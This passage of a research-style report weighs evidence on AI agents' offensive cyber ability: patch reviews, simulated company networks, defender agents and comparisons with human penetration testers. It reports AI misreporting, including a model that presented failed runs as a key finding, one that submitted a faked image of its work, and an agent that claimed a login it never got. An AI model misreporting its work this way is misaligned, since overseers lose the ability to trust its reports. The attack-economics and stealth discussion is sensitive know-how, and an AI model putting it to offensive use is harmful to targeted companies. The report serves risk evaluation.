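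OpenAI points out that tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write the tests to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found a valid patch for only one.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI grades agents by hand on jobs its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its October 2026 study covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

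One of the mistakes would have been hard for an automatic test to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues also reviewed models' work in October, and would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

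No model passed any task, but this is less striking than it sounds. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Grading is also all-or-nothing, so a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still fail it.

Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index, co-developed by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), measures the share of freelance projects on which human judges find an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

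CAIS also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of its work, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

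Original research is even harder to grade automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for running experiments. The graders gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

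Engineering didn't hold the agents back. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. Neither started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

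The agents had plenty of warning that their work was going badly. An AI reviewer read their drafts about fifteen times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer never saw a good paper, so it might have rejected any paper, but its specific criticisms were sound. Even clear feedback may not help an agent that can't think of a different approach.

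Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The set-up also required a paper, so an agent couldn't simply report that it had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same faults, but this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They didn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what the model can do in frontier AI research.

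### Large rewrites

In 2026 agents also completed programming jobs far larger than anything in these studies. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

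Rewriting an existing program, even one with half a million lines of working code, may be easier for an agent than writing a nine-page paper, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. The agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. It can also translate one part at a time and catch a mistake before building on it. If something goes wrong, users can stay on the old version. Nobody has to decide what the program is for, which is the kind of decision the research agents handled badly.

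People still supervised both projects. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, lets agents work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best score was 56% in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Google says its agents built an operating system, and that the final run needed "no additional guidance or corrections from a human". The newsletter AI as Normal Technology objects that Google doesn't define human intervention, and that the scaffold may have been tailored to this one task. If people improved the scaffold after watching earlier runs fail, it already contained some of their guidance when the final run began.

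Exploit development resembles a rewrite because an agent can test each attempt on a copy of the software. The rewrites are therefore a reason to expect that agents can develop long and complicated exploits, but they are much weaker evidence that agents can find the valuable documents in a stranger's network.

### Which faults would hinder an attack

Maintainers care about documentation, formatting and permanent tests because other people will have to read and change the code for years. Most attackers won't care about these things, because an exploit may run only once, and the agent can write another if it stops working. An attacker who judged the 15 submissions in METR's 2025 study only by whether they did their main job would have kept three. That is much closer to the number that passed the tests (four) than to the number the reviewers accepted (zero).

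The fact that maintainers rejected half of the patches that passed tests does not justify halving a cyber score, because some of their reasons are irrelevant to an attack. Criminals who sell a toolkit, or keep one working as software makers fix flaws, have needs closer to those of maintainers, but agents that can easily rewrite a tool also reduce the need for upkeep.

Other faults would matter more to an attacker than to a maintainer. If a patch breaks another part of a program, the maintainer sends it back. An exploit that breaks something else on a victim's server may crash the server, which ends the intruder's access and gives the staff a reason to investigate. A test that checks only for a flag would count that exploit as a success if the agent got the flag before the crash.

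Brittle code is another example. Suppose an exploit passes its test on one version of a program but works on only 30% of real installations. An attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into a single bank, but can expect 60 break-ins across 200 companies if the exploit goes unnoticed when it fails on the other 140. If each failure crashes a server, one of those 140 companies may trace the outage to the exploit and warn the rest.

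Software reviewers don't look for stealth. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the agents' patches before the maintainers saw them, because nobody had told the agents to clean up. On a victim's machine, such files would be evidence. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents saved an access token, a kind of password, among its project files. A similar mistake during an attack could lead investigators to the operator. An attacker could tell the agent to avoid both mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents increasingly ignored explicit instructions as the work went on.

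The table sorts the faults by their likely effect on two kinds of attack. None of these studies examined attack code, so the entries are judgments.

| Fault | Extortion of many companies | Theft from one company |
|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation or formatting | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Too little testing | Early victims serve as the test | Serious if there is only one chance |
| Brittle code | Fewer victims | May end the attack |
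| Damage to other software | May warn other targets | May expose the intruder |
| Leftover files or passwords | Helps investigators afterwards | May expose the intruder before the theft |
| Mistaking a set-up error for a finding | Loses one target | May rule out the right approach |
| Failure to start afresh | Small loss if each target has a fixed budget | Serious |
| Stopping with money left | Easy to fix | Easy to fix |

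Stopping early is easy to fix because a short program can restart the agent. Kirgis and colleagues used such a program in their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's failure to start afresh is harder to fix when there is only one target, because a restarted agent may make the same choices again.

METR's method would suit exploits as well as patches. Evaluators could give experienced penetration testers the exploits that passed an automatic check and ask which ones they would run on a client's live system. Penetration testers have to avoid outages, and sometimes detection too, because some clients want to know whether their security staff would notice an intruder. Testers' reasons for rejecting an exploit would therefore be much closer to an attacker's than a maintainer's reasons for rejecting a patch are.

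## Attacks on simulated company networks

A penetration tester who approves an exploit has judged only one step of an intrusion. A successful exploit gives the intruder control of one machine, which usually holds nothing valuable, so the intruder still has to find a way to other machines. Cyber ranges test this later part of the attack.

### What a range adds to single challenges

What an agent finds on one machine in a simulated network is useful mainly for reaching the next. A password in a settings file on a web server may open a database three machines later, if the agent still has the password and realises where to use it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents lose such information in sessions longer than eight hours. As the session record approached the limit of what the model could read at once, the scaffold summarised it, and the summary left out passwords and notes on machines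 the agent had already examined. The agent then scanned those machines again. When the agent saved its findings in a file for each machine, the problem was reduced but not eliminated.

A range also has machines that lead nowhere, as most did in AgentCyberRange, and routes that an agent can miss. In one 30-machine network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent took over all ten web servers and all ten employees' computers, but it never found the service that led to the databases, so it missed the other ten flags.

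Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* presents a benchmark of multi-stage attacks and describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to fix their own errors. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts at the multi-stage attacks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27%. Part of the gap between separate and multi-stage tasks comes from the scoring, since one success in several tries is an easier standard than an average. The failures Irregular describes suggest that testing tasks separately overestimates the risk, because a model that can do the individual tasks but can't combine them will look more dangerous than it is. Irregular argues instead that separate testing underestimates the risk.

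Ranges still leave out the choice of a victim, often the first foothold, and the people who work on a real network.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to progress from reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

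The builders arranged the flaws in a chain of 32 steps. AISI counts how many steps the agent completes, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. It usually averages the count over ten runs. Nine milestones mark the important points in the chain, and the last is full takeover of the network.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber testing in July 2026. Open access lets agents download tools, as a real attacker would, but it can make results unreliable when a test's solutions are public. In a commercial training network, one agent tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agent had looked up published solutions.

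In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

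AISI concluded that its estimate of AI capabilities can change with a later version of the same model. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence for this on its own, because a gap of three or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally good. The completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, strengthen the evidence.

### What six successes in ten imply about each step

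If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, the chain formula gives the success rate per step, p. For a model that finishes 60% of the time, p^32 = 0.6, so p = 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%. The table lists the per-step rates for the other results. The number of steps in Cooling Tower comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Result | Steps | Implied success per step |
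|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 32 | 96.3% |
| The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 32 | 98.4% |
| Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 | 7 | 84.2% |

Ten runs are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten runs is 26% to 88%, which corresponds to a success rate per step between 95.9% and 99.6%.

The assumption of equal, independent steps is also doubtful. The newer Mythos Preview has an implied success rate per step of 98.4% on The Last Ones and 84.2% on Cooling Tower, so a step in Cooling Tower is evidently a much larger piece of work. Steps within The Last Ones seem to differ too. An agent that averaged 16 steps, with the same chance of success at each, would finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and finished none of its ten runs, which would happen only about 9% of the time if the steps were equal. The seven runs that Mythos Preview failed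 to finish in April got through about 18 steps on average, compared with the 12 expected from equal steps. The samples are small, but both results suggest that a few hard steps late in the chain stop many runs.

Success at one step probably also affects later ones. An agent that maps the network carefully at the start will find the rest of the run easier, and one that overlooks a password may be stuck without it ten steps later.

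The 98.4% figure is the agent's chance of eventually getting past a step. The agent can retry a step many times, using only tokens, so it could reach this figure even if it often makes mistakes.

Predictions about longer attacks depend on whether some steps are harder than others. If every step had an independent 98.4% chance of success, a 64-step attack would succeed 36% of the time. But if one or two hard steps cause most of the failures, doubling the attack's length by adding easy steps would barely lower the success rate.

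### How progress grows with tokens

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that old models such as GPT-4o stop progressing early, while the newest make rapid progress after the first million tokens.

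A larger token budget helps only if the model can use it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026 that anyone can download, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether a stalled model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going. An attacker could fix poor planning with a better scaffold, but would need a better model or a person to supply a missing skill.

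Full runs are cheap. At the developers' prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older, and repeating the attack would not help if every run stalled at the same step.

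### A range with no planted route

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network, and AISI built harder ranges after models began to finish it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest of these, Zero Energy, whose designers did not deliberately include a way in. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate user account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers.

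*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that started on an attack machine with access to the network but no account on it. AISI's only guidance was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

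GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes still leave some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

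GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Time doesn't affect the score, but it would matter in a company with security staff, because a faster attack gives them less time to respond. A 15-hour attack that starts on Friday evening could finish on Saturday morning before anyone has looked at an alert.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run network. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Software on the machines could block suspicious activity, but no person or AI responded to alarms. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking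 into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore strong evidence about attacks on hardened internal systems but weak evidence about initial access.

In other respects, real companies may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no users and none of the forgotten old machines found in most networks, both of which often give intruders a way in. It also had no cloud services for managing accounts, which most organisations now use and which could help or hinder an attacker.

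### Ranges with defenders

In April, AISI said it would add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends testing agents against active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attack with and without AI agents defending the network.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest. It got the address of an entry point but no network map or passwords. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Defenders read the logs and could block connections, stop programs, change passwords or isolate a machine.

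The researchers tried three arrangements in two simulated networks, allowing an hour for each attack. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured. The two defending models did equally well except in one case, where their results differed by one flag.

| Defence | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
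| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine hardly helped in the larger network, because the attacker used one of the identical machines beside it. The paper's summary figure is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but this excludes these cases. A defending agent that controlled every machine stopped the attack completely and cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session.

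But the defenders in the 30-machine network stopped the attack by setting every machine to refuse connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable. This did no harm on a range without customers, but a company that did it would have shut down its own website. In Balassone and colleagues' contests, defenders lost their advantage once their systems had to keep working, which suggests that a fairer score would be less favourable to the defence.

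The researchers then moved to two more complex ranges from a commercial supplier of military and government exercises. One simulated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The defender had the administrative passwords for every machine and a 30-minute head start.

| Range and defender | Length of attack | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|
| Company, no defender | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 of 13 |
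| Company, Opus 4.6 | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 of 13 |
| Company, alias2-mini | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations, no defender | About 48 hours over several sessions | All 15 |
| Two organisations, Opus 4.6 | 6 hours 53 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations, alias2-mini | 4 hours 39 minutes | 0 of 15 |

In the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the users' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, which had recorded the defender's commands, found one of the new passwords there, and took control of every user account. The defence tripled the time the attack took and nearly halved the number of machines lost, but it didn't prevent the account takeover, which mattered most. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it then changed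 no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour.

Only one of the two zeros in the other range was the defender's doing. In that run, Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. In the other, the alias2-mini defender put its blocking rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network, but the attacker still failed because the organisations already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

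The comparison with the undefended attack is also uneven. Without a defender, one session of about four hours took only three machines, and one of about eleven hours took eight. Those are better comparisons for defended attacks of five to seven hours than the full 15. The result was also zero with alias2-mini's badly aimed defence, so chance may account for part of the drop from three. The researchers ran each defended contest on these two ranges only once, and they say that results this variable need more than single runs.

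The attacker was also noisy, even though the researchers told it to be stealthy. It scanned machines and guessed passwords so often that the monitoring system in the second range raised 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. The researchers think this makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a careful intruder. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models may be quieter, but a test that doesn't penalise alerts can't show whether they are.

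### Weak defences in ranges and in companies

In April, AISI concluded from The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access to them. In May, it wrote that its results don't show how these abilities will carry over to defended real-world systems.

Many real networks are also weakly defended, so that caution, though right, is less reassuring than it sounds. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames the growing danger on weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September but has found none that used new weaknesses. Similarly,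 the attack on Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' undefended company network exploited no software flaws and relied entirely on default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

Companies also can't easily copy the defences that worked best in the ranges. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that, in the tests with defenders, an agent needed control of every machine to stop the attack completely. Few companies would give that control to software that might lock itself out or take the website down.

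The danger a model poses to companies in general therefore depends heavily on how many of them resemble an undefended range. Suppose an attacker tries 200 companies, a quarter of which have nobody monitoring their networks. The agent compromises 60% of the unmonitored companies and 1% of the others, and these rates account for the initial break-in. The attacker can expect 31.5 successes, 30 of them at unmonitored companies. At $168 per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, each success costs about $1,070. If only one company in 50 is unmonitored, the attacker can expect about 4.4 successes at about $7,700 each.

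If the watched companies blocked every attack, they would prevent only 1.5 of the 31.5 break-ins in the first case. Evaluators can estimate the success rates by testing agents with and without defenders, but they need surveys of real networks to estimate the share of companies with nobody watching.

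## Agents compared with human attackers

An agent's success rate against a simulated company doesn't show how much danger the agent adds, because a person might have broken in just as easily. Researchers can check this by giving people the same task. Comparing agents with people also lets researchers score agents on real networks, where they can't calculate the share of flaws an agent found because nobody knows the total.

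### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and human professionals on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The researchers added no machines of their own.

The ten professionals were recruited through referrals and security organisations. Six had found high-severity or critical flaws in published software, and one of the six ran a penetration testing firm. Each received $2,000 and a student-level account, and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The rules banned destructive actions and any activity outside the listed subnets.

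In ARTEMIS, the agent Lin and colleagues built, a supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated among five supervising models from three companies and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to check the findings. Each valid one earned points for how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and to exploit (E), both on a scale of 1 to 10, and for its severity (W), which ranged from 1 for a purely informational finding to 8 for a critical one:

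- exploited: D + E + W
- confirmed but not exploited: D − 0.2E + W

A critical flaw with D and E of 3 was therefore worth 14 points if the participant exploited it and 10.4 otherwise.

| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
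| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an older scaffold), GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The version with several models came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. The published scores imply that the multi-model version confirmed two of the five critical flaws it found without exploiting them. If only exploited flaws counted, it would come third.

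Lin and colleagues say that their sample was too small for statistical tests. Conditions were also uneven. The winner had studied the network from outside before the timed period began, and the researchers designed a second version of their scaffold after studying how one of the strongest participants worked. If that was the version that came second, it had help that no professional had.

The agents' reports were less reliable than the professionals'. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Without a flag to confirm whether a step worked, an intruder that makes this mistake may plan its next steps around access it doesn't have.

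The version of the agent that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. The GPT-5 version, which cost about $18 an hour, was a different one. Neither figure includes the cost of the person who watched the agent throughout, which a careful company would have to pay but an attacker wouldn't.

The study also shows that a CTF score can be a poor guide to performance on a real network. On Cybench, a public set of CTFs, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, whereas ARTEMIS could summarise its progress and carry on. That ability matters little in a CTF because the tasks are short.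 Each set-up ran only once on the network, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What permission to attack changes

Ranges contain only what their builders thought to include. The university's network had old equipment, forgotten settings and thousands of machines with nothing wrong, so participants had to decide where to spend their time. Some of the equipment also gave one side an advantage that nobody would have designed into a test. Eight of the ten professionals found an unprotected remote-control page for Windows machines. ARTEMIS, which couldn't operate graphical pages well, reported minor flaws in the same product and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

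Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, but found one only with the fullest hint. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. The AgentCyberRange results suggested the same for web applications.

To get permission for the test, the researchers gave up some of this realism. Participants started with an account and a connection to the private subnets, so they didn't need to break in first, and phishing counted as unsafe under the rules for agents. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. One of the researchers watched each agent and could stop it at any time, although nobody had to.

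These conditions also applied to the professionals, but may not have affected both sides equally. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helpers at once, which could attract attention if the network's staff were trying to stop it. The scoring also rewarded finding many flaws. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and looked for another. An intruder trying to steal something valuable needs only one route to it, so the ranking may overstate how well ARTEMIS would do as an attacker.

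### Novices with chatbots and novices with agents

A comparison with professionals doesn't show whether AI would help someone who has never broken into a computer system. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of less skilled people, which AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of challenges. These covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half the participants could use chat models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

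AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either.

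The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each comparison had about 39 people on each side, too few for a rise from 20% to 38% to be statistically significant. Refusals may also have reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI access received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a program hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same.

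That conclusion is plausible, but no novices took part in the second study. The researchers knew what a hung program looked like and what a solved challenge required. The models were also newer and worked as agents instead of answering questions, so the comparison shows that the danger from novices rose, but not how much of the rise came from better models. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. This makes the cost figure slightly too low, though a real attacker could benefit in the same way if a company hadn't cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

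RAND also warns that CTFs leave out the help AI gives defenders. So the result shows that novices can probably carry out the technical work against a passive target, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would avoid getting caught.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

When a person works with a chatbot, the person has to describe the situation, carry out the advice and report what happened, and any mistake they make lowers the model's measured success. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model chooses correctly at each step with 98% probability. Working alone, it completes 67% of attacks. With a novice who mishandles one step in ten, it completes only 8%. With an expert who catches half of the model's mistakes, it completes 82%. The same model can therefore appear nearly harmless or very capable, depending on who, if anyone, works with it.

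*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human teams at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The 41 participants studied could use an AI assistant. Most were undergraduates, and 17 were new to capture-the-flag contests. The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32.

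The researchers read 2,299 messages between participants and the assistant and found that vague prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices tended to repeat a question, hoping for a better answer, while experts supplied technical details. Participants also complained about refusals, which the agents didn't encounter in the same way.

This is better evidence than RAND's comparison, because people and agents faced the same new challenges at the same time. But the agent that came second was the best of 12 combinations of scaffold and model, and an attacker might not know in advance which combination to choose. With weaker models, all the scaffolds did about equally badly.

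A novice can leave an agent to work alone, so the agent's solo success rate is roughly the least that a novice could achieve with it, provided that the novice can set it up, give it a goal and avoid interfering. This wasn't true of chatbots, because a person had to type in the commands. Trials of people with chatbots were a reasonable measure of the danger from novices in 2025, but they now underestimate it.

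Tang and colleagues also found that some challenges that were hard for agents were manageable for people, and vice versa, so an expert working with an agent should be able to solve more than either would alone.

### One route through a real cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute attacked a staging copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the working version but no real data or users. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and aimed to reach other researchers' data or credentials.

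The team tried three methods. A coding agent that reviewed the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were harmless or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. Better results came from an autonomous agent working on the live copy, and from a security researcher who approved each of a model's actions and followed up the best leads by hand. Both found the same previously unknown misconfiguration, which an ordinary user could exploit in five steps to get into other users' work. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens.

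AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is an informal comparison with people, since nobody timed a human expert on the same task. The £150 also excludes the cost of the staff who built the test and checked the results.

This single case shows that models can find multi-step routes that a range's designers didn't put there, which could previously be disputed. AISI's later Zero Energy results confirm this on a simulated network. But one case can't establish how often an agent would succeed elsewhere. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, and organisations have more reason to publish an exercise that found something than one that didn't.

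The exercise also doesn't show whether the intruder would have got away with the data, because it didn't test whether staff would have responded to alarms in time. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

Repeating such exercises across many organisations would give a better idea of how common these flaws are. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* covers nine British government organisations. Their staff used AI to search their public code for a month and found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, but others were already known and covered by other protections. Experts designed the searches and checked the results, so the figures show what a skilled team using AI can find in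 published code, not what an agent can break into.

### Which people to compare with

The right comparison depends on who would otherwise carry out the attack. If the worry is that AI will create new attackers, evaluators should compare novices who have an agent with novices who have only a search engine. An agent that ranks below every professional could still greatly increase the number of people able to attack a poorly defended company. Aguirre and colleagues' control group shows how little novices managed without AI, but there is still no trial that gives current agents to novices.

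Working professionals are the better comparison if the worry is that existing criminals will attack more companies, because the agent doesn't need to be the best to make attacks cheaper and more numerous. Ten hours of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $182, so ten hours against each of 200 companies would cost about $36,000. All 200 attacks could happen on the same day, while one professional would need about a year of full-time work to put in the same hours. The agent's median-level performance is enough to make this worrying, if it carries over to networks whose staff respond to attacks.

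Whether AI teams appear to outperform human teams in a hacking contest can depend on which teams are compared. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November 2025 contest between teams using AI and teams without it. Across the whole field, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69. The best AI teams were three to four times as fast, but the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team finished 32.

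For espionage against a well-defended target, the comparison should be a skilled team with months to work, and none of these studies had one. Lin and colleagues note that even an ordinary penetration test lasts one to two weeks. Their results suggest that a team might find many more flaws than one person. No professional found more than 13 valid flaws, but the ten together found 49 different ones, because most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. ARTEMIS found nine, far fewer than the group. Ten copies of the agent would also find more flaws than one would, but perhaps not ten times as many, since copies of the same model may look in the same places.

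The ten professionals spent only about 100 hours in total, so even their combined result is weak evidence of what a government's hackers could do in six months. The comparison also used 2025 models, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked on Zero Energy for almost two days at a time. In a new comparison, agents would probably do better against humans than they did in this one, at least over ten hours.

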